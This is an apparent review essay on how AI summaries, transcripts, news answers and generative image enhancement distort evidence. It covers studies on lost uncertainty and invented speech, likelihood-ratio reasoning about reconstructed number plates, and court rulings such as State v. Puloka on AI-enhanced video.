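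Repeated rewriting can strengthen the effect. A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A finding that passes from a scan report to a discharge letter and then to a patient leaflet could lose its stated uncertainty, even if no single rewrite looks careless.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because a language model judged the changes and human raters agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found the same tendency in a separate set of documents. The researchers used a fixed list of phrases, such as "possible" and "cannot exclude", to find 9,184 expressions of doubt or denial in 1,200 clinical documents. Without special instructions, three models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about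 two in five expressions into definite statements. Du and colleagues favoured documents with many different levels of certainty, so ordinary notes would give a model fewer chances to make these errors.

A summary can also apply a finding to more people or situations than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. Among the summaries of those abstracts, 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one, as did 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in model summaries of full articles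 as in summaries by medical experts.

These counts probably overstate the number of serious errors, because a change of tense alone counts as an error. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat. A model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, and this counted as a generalisation. Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense, so a model that merely writes more conversationally will score badly.

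All ten of those models are now old. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists, laypeople and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate general claims from psychology and medicine. The models judged the claims more widely applicable and more credible than either group of people did. This might explain why models write such claims, but it doesn't show how often newer models put them in summaries. The best evidence on later models comes from Belem and colleagues. When they asked for scientific findings in the style of a newspaper, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5 models changed how certain the findings sounded about three-quarters of the time.

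An accurate summary of an abstract can still overstate what a study found if the abstract itself overstates it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on papers from a few journals. In some fields, the model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion.

### Speech that nobody spoke

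Many summaries start from an automatic transcript, which can itself contain invented text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented passages were more common for speakers with longer silences.

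Whisper works partly like a language model, choosing words that fit the sound and are likely to follow one another. During a silence, the correct output is a blank, but the sound does little to narrow the choice, so any words it produces come mainly from what it learned about typical speech.

The usual score for transcription hides the problem. Word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

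where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. An invented ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word consultation raises the rate by one percentage point, as much as ten harmless slips such as "a" for "the".

Koenecke and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to current transcription programs, which may invent much less, though a low word error rate would not show that they do. A direct test is to play a program silence, coughing or traffic noise, since any word it prints must then be invented. Some systems remove silences before transcription, which prevents inventions there but may also delete quiet speech.

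A false sentence in a transcript is hard to catch later. A summary that repeats it agrees with the transcript, so a reader can find the error only by checking the recording. If a clinic deletes its recordings after transcription, nobody can make that check.

### Answers about the news

News assistants search for articles and then write an answer, so their errors can come from the search, the articles or the model's memory. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that 22 media organisations in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation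 of opinion from fact.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the four assistants' answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and about 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. If all four gave the same number of answers, Gemini accounted for 58% of the answers with sourcing problems, and the other three had such problems in about 17% of theirs on average.

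The assistants chose their own articles, and an outdated article was enough to spoil an answer, so these figures are not error rates for summarising a document that the user supplies. They also do not describe current assistants. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 results the following July.

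### How researchers score faithfulness

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so researchers usually have software do it. A common method splits a summary into separate claims, compares each one with the source and calculates

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of claims that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in the summary}}$$

The score depends on how finely the method splits the text. "The board approved £80,000 for boilers" scores 0 if it is treated as a single claim. If it is split into three, it scores 0.67, because the board did approve money and the money was for boilers, but the amount is wrong. The misleading omission in the minutes scores 1. To catch it, someone has to list the important points in the source and check whether the summary includes them.

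Williams applied an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one passage implies another, to every sentence and counted the sentence as faithful if the probability exceeded 0.5. Other researchers use a model judge, a language model that compares the summary with the source and outputs a verdict. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) breaks that verdict into separate questions. Six of them concern certainty, including whether the summary leaves out words such as "may" or presents a preliminary finding as established.

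Models can rank differently depending on how they are scored. Liu and colleagues used four automatic scoring methods, and no model came first on all four. When the methods checked claims against only the source document, they rejected about 15% of the claims in the EU's official summaries of its own laws. Some of those summaries may contain mistakes, but a more likely explanation is that the software often failed to find or recognise the supporting passage.

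Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examines two collections of labelled news summaries. In one, a summary counts as inconsistent if any of three experts gives it less than full marks. In the other, a sentence counts as inconsistent only if at least two of three experts reject it. One expert's objection would therefore be enough in the first collection but not in the second.

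Atasoy and colleagues had two people review cases in which the original label disagreed with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or both. When the two models agreed with each other against the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. This suggests many of the labels were wrong, but the reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. Reviewing some cases without the explanations could have ruled this out.

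Model judges also favour their own work. In tests by Liu and colleagues, four other models rated human summaries 0.49 points more faithful than Claude Opus 4.6's. When Claude was added as a fifth judge, the gap fell to 0.26.

The choice of reference can reverse a result. When Liu and colleagues checked summaries of scientific papers against the papers alone, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models' summaries averaged 0.741. When the scoring methods could also consult the web, the human summaries scored higher. These human summaries were news articles for the general public, and their writers had added true background that was not in the papers. On the other four types of material, the human summaries scored higher with or without the web.

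The right rule depends on the purpose. Accurate background is helpful in a news article, and the instructions for that task invited explanations of technical terms. In a medical record, "the patient has no allergies" is an unsupported claim if nobody asked about allergies, even if it is true.

### Quotations, checks and "not stated"

One remedy is to attach an exact quotation from the source to each statement. An ordinary text search can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, which is more reliable than asking another language model to check. A link without a quotation is weaker, because a model can invent links too. The EBU and BBC list invented sources and links among the errors in their guide to news assistants. Even a genuine quotation may not support the statement beside it, and it can leave out important details, as "bills fell by 12%" leaves out the windows.

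Kalai and Vempala's argument implies that the remedy is to check each claim, but this works only as well as the checker. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 67 claims, 18 false and 49 true, and misses two false ones. A person then has to reject nearly three false warnings for every real error the checker catches, and may start to ignore the warnings.

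Asking a model to check its own draft has helped a little. Liu and colleagues had each model look for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, then revise its summary. Raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness 68% of the time before the revision and 64% afterwards. Extra reading material helped even less in Williams's test, where giving the models ten related research abstracts for each trial raised the share of faithful sentences by 1.3 percentage points.

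A model must also be allowed to write "not stated". When the source is a document, a reader can check this answer by looking for the information there, which is not possible with "I don't know" from a model writing from memory. Williams's results show that permission alone is not enough, since unsupported claims remained the main fault. A form with a separate field for each required fact, and "not stated" as an accepted entry, would at least make the gaps easier to see.

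The wording of instructions affects accuracy, sometimes in unexpected ways. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled. Du and colleagues told models specifically to keep uncertain statements uncertain, which reduced but did not eliminate the loss of uncertainty. Naming the specific error may work better than a general demand for accuracy, but the two studies used different models and measured different faults.

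The evidence on randomness also conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a model's least random setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word made changes in certainty more common. A user who picks the least random setting to avoid generalised conclusions may therefore get more changes in certainty.

*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that the most important thing about an omission is whether readers can recover what was removed. It calls for research tools to report how much they left out and how easily a reader could get it back. A summary of the boiler trial could leave out the windows and still be safe to use if it linked to the full discussion and hinted that there was an objection, since few readers would otherwise look for one.

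### Whether fluency and brevity cause errors

A short summary has less room for qualifications, and words such as "may" and "in this sample" are easy to cut. This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' test, in which raters judged model summaries less concise after revisions that made them more faithful. But models often change the certainty of a statement even when they don't need to shorten it. In Belem and colleagues' test, they did so in 37.5 to 64% of cases when paraphrasing a single scientific sentence.

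Other results favour shorter summaries. In Liu and colleagues' test, the human summaries were shorter and more faithful than the models'. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) reports that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%. Part of such an improvement may arise because shorter summaries make fewer claims, so more summaries are free of errors even if each claim is no more reliable. A length limit may also cause more omissions.

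Fluency has mixed effects too. All five models that Belem and colleagues tested changed the certainty of scientific findings more often when rewriting them as news. Some replaced cautious wording with phrases typical of science journalism, such as "scientists have discovered". But when rewriting radiology sentences in plain language for patients, four of the five models changed the certainty less often than when they paraphrased the same kind of sentence. GPT-5.4-nano's rate fell from 25.8% to 12.5%. Readable prose does not have to be overconfident, and the style a user asks for may matter more than how smoothly the result reads.

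## How much a reconstruction is worth as evidence

A reconstruction with several false details can still be useful evidence, and one without any can be useless. What matters is how far it should change someone's mind about a particular claim. Forensic scientists measure this with the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{alternative})}$$

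Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, explain the ratio to lawyers. If the ratio is 10,000, the findings are 10,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if the alternative is. A ratio of 1 is neutral, and a ratio below 1 favours the alternative. They criticise reporting only that glass on a suspect's clothes is "consistent with" a broken window, because this ignores the other version of events. The same criticism applies to a reconstruction that passes the consistency check, since every member of the feasible set passes it.

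The odds on the claim after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 4 turns odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7. It is a mistake to read that ratio as meaning that the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, calls this mistake the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy.

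People often confuse three questions about a piece of evidence: whether the item is authentic, whether the process that made it is reliable, and whether a particular detail bears on the claim. An image can come from the right camera, with a signed record of every step, and from a program that is usually accurate, yet the disputed digit may still have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false.

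The ratio also depends on the claim. In a burglary example from Champod and colleagues, a suspect's DNA profile is over a billion times more probable if he left the blood on a broken window than if a stranger did. His DNA on a hammer has a ratio of only about 400 for the claim that he handled it, because the DNA could have got there indirectly.

### A partly legible digit

Suppose again that 30% of the characters in one position on a number plate are 8s and the rest are 3s. This time the photograph is a little better, and a reading of it is right 80% of the time, whichever digit is there. A reading of "8" has an 80% probability if the digit is an 8 and a 20% probability if it is a 3, so its likelihood ratio is 4. That reading would raise the probability of an 8 from 30% to 63%, while a reading of "3" would lower it from 30% to 10%.

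A posterior sampler therefore prints an 8 in 63% of cases after the first reading and in 10% after the second. If the true digit is an 8, the chance that the sampler prints an 8 is

$$0.8 \times 0.632 + 0.2 \times 0.097 = 0.525$$

If the true digit is a 3, the chance is $0.2 \times 0.632 + 0.8 \times 0.097 = 0.204$. The ratio is about 2.6. Someone who sees only the printed 8 should consider it 52% likely to be right, even though it looks as sharp as a digit on a new plate.

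| Output | Mean squared error | Wrong digits | Best judge's success | Likelihood ratio of an output that favours "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey mixture | 0.143 | no digit given | 100% | 4 |
| Most probable digit | 0.200 | 20% | 54% | 4 |
| Random draw from the posterior | 0.285 | 28.5% | 50% | 2.6 |

The grey mixture keeps the full ratio because its shade differs between the two readings, but the random draw loses some of it because chance sometimes makes the draw go against the reading.

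The original smudge looks the same for both digits, so a sampler prints an 8 in 30% of cases whichever digit is on the plate. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the printed 8 is no evidence of which digit is there.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a reconstruction is worth as evidence. If 10% of the characters were 8s and the rest were 3s, a 3 would still be more probable after a reading of "8". A program that prints the most probable digit would therefore always print "3". It would be right 90% of the time, but an investigator would learn nothing about any particular plate from its output.

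### No processing adds information about the source

The loss in the table is an instance of the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory that Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, take as their starting point. In the notation used for compression, with $X$ the source, $Y$ the observation and $\hat{X}$ the reconstruction, it is

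$$I(X;\hat{X}) \le I(X;Y)$$

The reconstruction cannot contain more information about the source than the observation does. In the digit example, the reading contains 0.24 bits about the true digit and the random draw contains 0.07.

The inequality assumes that all the program's information about this particular source came through the observation. A phone whose software was trained on pictures of the moon breaks that assumption when it photographs the moon, and a program may break it when restoring a famous face that appeared in its training pictures. For a stranger's face or an ordinary number plate, the program has only general information about faces or plates, so it would add the same strokes to an identical smudge on any other car's plate.

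### Why enhancement can still help

People sharpen photographs because it helps them extract more of the information in the picture. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits only how much information the picture contains.

In *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025), 100 untrained people judged whether pairs of photographs, one sharp and one reduced in resolution, showed the same man. When the smaller face had only 10 pixels between the eyes, people were right 50.7% of the time, while a face-recognition program was right on 95.3% of the same pairs. The low-resolution faces contained plenty of information that people could not use, and processing that made it visible would help them without adding anything to it.

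Turgeman and Tirer prove that the same is true of computer classifiers, which sort items into classes. No processing can help an ideal classifier that knows every probability, but a real one has to estimate the typical member of each class from limited examples, and every irrelevant measurement adds error to the estimate. For a simple bell-curve model with two classes, they prove that for any finite number of examples, some processing improves accuracy.

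Suppose each item consists of 1,000 numbers and the classifier has ten examples of each class. For one moderate separation between the classes, the paper's approximate formula gives an error rate of 30%. Discarding data by reducing each item to 100 numbers that preserve the difference between the classes cuts the rate to about 10%. An ideal classifier would have an error rate of 2.3% on either version.

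The other benefit comes from general knowledge. A viewer who doesn't know which typefaces number plates use will do better with a program that uses that information. The information can be true and useful, but it is about plates in general, so the viewer needs to know how much of the picture came from it.

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a given program helps people. In *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) showed 135 people enlarged versions of very small pictures of 30 celebrities. Two neural networks had enlarged some of the pictures, and plain interpolation the rest. The networks' pictures looked much better, but the average difference in recognition was less than one percentage point. The effect varied a lot between faces. Enlargement by neural network raised recognition of Bruce Willis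 by 32 points and lowered recognition of Hillary Clinton, whom it made look younger, by 25.

Those networks are now old, the two groups of viewers differed greatly in size, and three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, which makes forensic imaging tools. Velan and colleagues suggest that the networks smoothed away the distinctive features people use to recognise a face. They expect less trouble with number plates, which are standardised, and cite studies in which neural networks read degraded plates well.

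### Counting the same evidence twice

A program that reports "63% likely to be an 8" has already taken into account that only 30% of characters are 8s. A police officer who remembers that 8s are less common than 3s and lowers the probability again will get 42% and look for a 3. After a reading of "3", the same mistake raises the probability of a 3 from 90% to 96%. Counting the frequencies twice biases the estimate toward whatever is more common.

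An investigator can correct for this by dividing the program's odds by its prior odds, which recovers the likelihood ratio of 4, and then applying whatever base rate fits the case. If there are only two suspected cars, one with a 3 and the other with an 8, and they are equally suspicious, the correct probability of the 8 is 80%. This requires the program's maker to disclose the prior, but few image programs have one that anybody could write down.

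A single sharp picture doesn't come with odds, so a viewer can't divide out the base rate. Suppose a program turns an uninformative smudge into a "3", the more common digit. A viewer who knows that 70% of characters are 3s and treats the picture as an 80% reliable reading will be 90% sure that the character is a 3. The viewer should be only 70% sure, because the picture contains only the base rate, which the viewer already knew.

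People can also count the same observation twice. Suppose an officer reads an 8 in the photograph and a program agrees. Both used the same photograph, so if the program noticed nothing that the officer missed, the ratio is still 4 and the probability 63%. Treating the two readings as independent would wrongly raise the ratio to 16 and the probability to 87%.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found this error among 227 professional radiologists. They assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI program's estimate of the probability of each disease. The program was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came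 from the same X-ray. Giving them the patient's clinical history did help, since that was new information. The program dates from 2019, so its accuracy is no guide to that of current AI, but the radiologists' mistakes do not depend on its age.

### Several outputs from one model

More pictures generated from the same smudge provide no evidence beyond the smudge itself, because they differ only in the program's random choices. When several posterior samples all show an 8, the likelihood ratio rises towards that of the original reading but does not exceed it.

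| Samples that all show an 8 | True likelihood ratio | Ratio if someone treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 17 |
| 10 | 4.0 | about 12,800 |

Repeated sampling is still worthwhile because it recovers information that a single sample loses. A second photograph is better if its errors are unrelated to those in the first, because the likelihood ratios can then be multiplied. Two readings of "8", each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16.

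Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, measured how much repeated outputs can vary. They had ChatGPT remove a medical mask from a photograph of one US senator 100 times, then used a face-recognition program to compare each result with the senator's official portrait. The similarity scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Two genuine photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people 0.04. Someone without the portrait could not have told which output was the closest likeness. Close agreement among the outputs would not have shown that they were accurate, because a program can fill in the same wrong chin every time. Gemini's 100 outputs for a senator varied less, from 0.21 to 0.36, but scored lower on average.

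### The best picture for a decision

The most faithful image and the most realistic one can both be worse for a decision than some third image. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, extended Blau and Michaeli's function by asking how often a classifier will put the restored image into the wrong one of two classes. For a fixed classifier $c_0$, they define

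$$C(D,P) = \min_{p_{\hat{X} \mid Y}} \varepsilon(\hat{X} \mid c_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D, \quad d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}}) \le P$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. They prove that it has the same general shape as the original curve. It too could be flat, so the proof alone does not establish a conflict in every problem, but the digit table contains one. The grey mixture has the lowest squared error, the random draw is the most realistic, and printing the most probable digit gives the fewest wrong digits.

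Liu and colleagues also prove that processing can never lower the error rate of the best possible classifier. It leaves that rate unchanged if it never gives the same output for two inputs that favour different answers. For example, blurring the leaves on a tree doesn't raise the error rate when the question is whether a lorry stood beside it. When the forward model is known, they advise classifying the degraded image directly, using a classifier trained on similarly degraded examples. When it is unknown, they recommend training the restoration program to reduce wrong decisions as well as visible error.

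Medical studies give examples of the conflict. In *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach* (2022), a neural network removed noise from heart scans and improved their fidelity scores, but defects became harder to detect. The researchers suspected that the network had smoothed away small defects along with the noise.

Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, scanned 44 cancer patients at three X-ray doses. AI reconstruction cut the noise by 40% compared with an older method, but at the normal dose radiologists found 83% of the lesions with either method. AI reconstruction also did not recover detail that the lower-dose scans had failed to record. Radiologists found 79% of lesions up to 10 millimetres with the older method at the normal dose, but only 55% with AI at about half the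 dose and 45% at about a third.

*Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* (Bellmann, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that AI reconstruction did help. Thirteen radiologists looked for a faint, one-centimetre lesion in scans of artificial necks. Given one image with a lesion and one without, they would rate the one with the lesion as more suspicious 72% of the time with AI reconstruction, 70% with the older method and 67% with the oldest. The scan data were the same each time, so the gain came from making existing information easier to see. This is compatible with the liver study, where lesions larger than a centimetre also mostly remained visible at low doses.

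### How people judge what they see

People are poor at noticing when an image is no longer informative. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues, accuracy fell from 66.2% with 30 pixels between the eyes to 35.9% with 5. Certainty fell only from 79.3% to 70.7%, on a scale where a firm answer counts as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. The pairs of faces were deliberately difficult, which lowered accuracy throughout. No AI had enhanced the faces, so viewers can be overconfident even about visibly poor images. It is less clear whether sharpening makes this worse, since Velan and colleagues measured recognition but not confidence.

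The evidence on wrong advice is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters had made up the suggestions. A real product might be wrong less often, which could make radiologists trust it more.

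Readers do not always trust fluent writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that peer reviewers in research by Hadan and colleagues often judged AI-assisted papers more polished but less substantive. The reviewers also guessed wrongly about which papers had involved AI, and gave less credit to those they suspected. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text encourages overreliance, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

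*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare workers, found that respondents checked about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had already encountered errors checked more. Some respondents may have sensibly focused on the riskiest passages, but a survey cannot distinguish this from carelessness.

A general warning may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Showing a probability has mixed effects. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions improved diagnoses when the program was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. An accurate estimate of 50% should do no harm to someone who combines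 it correctly with other information, but it led the radiologists away from better judgements of their own. None of these experiments tested marking the doubtful detail itself, for example with an uncertainty map, so the benefit to viewers remains unproven.

### From a lead to proof

How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of being wrong. Agarwal and colleagues use a standard rule for decisions: act on a claim if

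$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the claim is true, $c_{FP}$ is the cost of acting when it is false, and $c_{FN}$ is the cost of failing to act when it is true. The table applies the rule to the claim that the digit is an 8, with invented costs.

| Use | Cost of a false "8" relative to a missed one | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 30% |
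|---|---|---|---|
| Lead to follow | 0.05 | 5% | 0.12 |
| Triage aid, to decide which cases a person examines first | 0.25 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Ground for a decision, such as stopping a driver | 4 | 80% | 9.3 |
| Proof | 99 | 99% | 231 |

A reading of "8", with its ratio of 4, is enough for the first two uses. A fabricated 8, with a ratio of 1, is also enough, but only because a 30% chance already justified the check. A program's success in finding leads is therefore weak evidence that its pictures are informative. An investigator following leads should check the cars with an 8 even after a reading of "3". For proof, the investigator would need readings of "8" from four independent photographs. Samples from a single photograph would not be enough, however many were taken.

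The Forensic Science Regulator makes a similar distinction between investigative and evaluative opinions. In an investigative opinion, the expert suggests explanations for the findings without stating how strongly the findings support any of them. In an evaluative opinion, the expert compares how probable the findings are under two opposing accounts, usually expressing the result as a likelihood ratio.

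The tests on masked senators show how much the two uses can differ. Cooper and Farid tested 91 senators with a face-recognition program set to confuse one pair of strangers in a hundred. It matched 92% of the AI-unmasked faces to the right person, but in a search of a million people, that setting would also produce about 10,000 false matches. If the program were set to confuse only one pair in a million, the same search would produce about one false match, but the chance of finding the right person would fall to 48%, so a match would still be more likely to be wrong than right. These false-match rates come from genuine photographs, and the rates for generated faces could be higher.

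A search like this can at most supply names, which investigators then have to check against evidence other than the reconstruction. If they find a suspect because his face resembles the reconstruction, presenting that resemblance later as confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

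## AI-enhanced images and AI-written reports in policing and the courts

An investigator can follow a weak lead and then drop it, but a court has to decide whether jurors may see an enhanced recording. The best-known American ruling on generative enhancement is *State of Washington v. Puloka*, from the King County Superior Court in March 2024. The defence wanted to show the jury the enhanced recording in that case.

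### State of Washington v. Puloka

Prosecutors charged Puloka with murder after a shooting at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, killed three people. A bystander had recorded about ten seconds of blurry video of the shooting on an iPhone. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, a summary for law students, the defence said the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before firing in self-defence. The defence hired a videographer to make the footage clearer with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro.

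Topaz Video AI, a collection of more than 30 AI models, is popular with documentary makers. Cizek describes how Jeremy Workman used it on 25 hours of old footage for *Secret Mall Apartment* (2024), enlarging frames from 320 by 240 pixels to 4K, which has more than 100 times as many pixels. Viewers of the film are not harmed if the software makes up the texture of a wall.

The videographer had worked with video since 1993 and acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He did not know which videos Topaz had used to train its models, or whether the models were generative, and he agreed that the algorithms were opaque and proprietary. The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half for the defence. Fredericks said that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, and that objects had changed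 shape and colour.

He also said that the software had removed information. A compressed video stores some frames in full and predicts others from their neighbours, so a detail in a predicted frame may itself be an estimate by the compression software. An analyst can work out from the original file which frames were predicted, but nobody could do so from the enhanced video.

Washington's courts apply the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 decision, to new scientific techniques. The side offering the evidence has to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Film-makers use Topaz all the time, so much depended on which community was relevant. Judge McCullough chose forensic video analysts. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's article for defence lawyers, recounts that the judge found these analysts had not peer-reviewed the software, could not reproduce its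 results and did not generally accept it.

The judge also found that the enhanced video did not meet Washington's Rule 702, which requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful. He excluded it under Rule 403 as well, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The video, he wrote, "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and showed what the model "thinks" should be there. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington court rejects novel use of AI-enhanced video in trial* adds that he feared a long "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

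Another defence expert could still testify from the original footage, and KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar triple* reports that both sides would use it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received life without parole.

### Adjusting recorded pixels and generating new ones

The sixteenfold increase in pixels is a weaker objection than it sounds, because forensic analysts routinely enlarge pictures. Any program that makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high has to supply 15 new pixels for every recorded one, so the important question is where it gets their values.

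The guidance that Fredericks relied on comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include federal, state and local police agencies. It describes three standard methods of enlargement. Nearest neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel, bilinear interpolation blends the closest pixels, weighted by distance, and bicubic interpolation blends a wider group in a similar way. For small objects, SWGDE considers nearest neighbour the most accurate because it does the least to disguise how few pixels the camera recorded.

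Suppose a camera records two neighbouring pixels with brightness 40 and 80, and an analyst enlarges them to eight pixels. The last row of the table is an invented example of what a generative program might return.

| Method | The eight pixels | Average of the first four and last four |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 40, 40, 40, 40, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 40 and 80 |
| Bilinear | 40, 40, 45, 55, 65, 75, 80, 80 | 45 and 75 |
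| Generative program | 60, 60, 20, 20, 20, 100, 100, 100 | 40 and 80 |

The generative program has drawn a crisp dark stroke, three pixels wide, which could be part of a letter. If each recorded pixel is the average of the scene in front of it, this stroke matches the recording exactly, and the bilinear version does not. Agreement with the recording therefore doesn't distinguish the accepted methods from the new ones. The bilinear values follow from the two recorded numbers by a formula anyone can check by hand, while the stroke depends on the training pictures.

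Resch writes that the older methods import no outside assumptions about what a scene looks like, which is nearly right. Blending does assume that brightness changes smoothly between pixels, which is false at the edge of a letter. But the assumption is the same for every picture, and it causes visible blur without ever turning a smudge into a particular digit.

SWGDE warns that with machine-learning enlargement it can be "challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to repeat them accurately. This objection is sensible when nobody has recorded the program's settings, but makers could meet it by fixing the version and the random numbers. The other side could then check what an analyst did, but the program would still add the same false detail every time.

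Wang (2026) argues in *Beyond Blur*, an article on licence plates, that calling an image "blurred" does not identify what degraded it, and that an interpretation should be only as strong as the evidence supports. Movement, poor focus and heavy compression each damage a plate differently, so each needs a different forward model, and no standard correction works for all of them. An analyst who treats motion blur as poor focus can produce misleading edges even without using AI.

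### Court decisions before and after Puloka

Courts accepted digital enhancement long before generative models. K&L Gates' *People v. Saibu* summarises a 2011 California appeal in which the court allowed still photographs that an expert had taken from surveillance video and enhanced in Photoshop. The expert had used the program for eight years, and other witnesses testified that the video matched what they had seen. The court also noted that an appellate court in Washington, where *Puloka* was heard, had already found Photoshop enhancement of fingerprints to be generally accepted.

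Photoshop now also includes generative tools, so a court can no longer tell from the program's name which kind of processing an analyst used.

As of December 2025, according to Resch, no published American decision had approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence, and no appellate court had reversed *Puloka*. This record only weakly supports excluding such video, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts and many such rulings are never published. Judges may also have admitted enhanced footage without objection.

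Two prominent decisions of 2026 concerned other uses of AI. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction based partly on a video from a device that police never found. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the defendant's tattoo, while the defence had offered no evidence that this particular video was fake. Bontke (2026) reports in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence after judge relied on AI-generated victim* that the court upheld a manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the dead man. The first case was about whether a recording was genuine, and in the second everyone knew that the video was artificial. An enhanced video falls between the two because AI has altered it, but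 it is based on a genuine recording.

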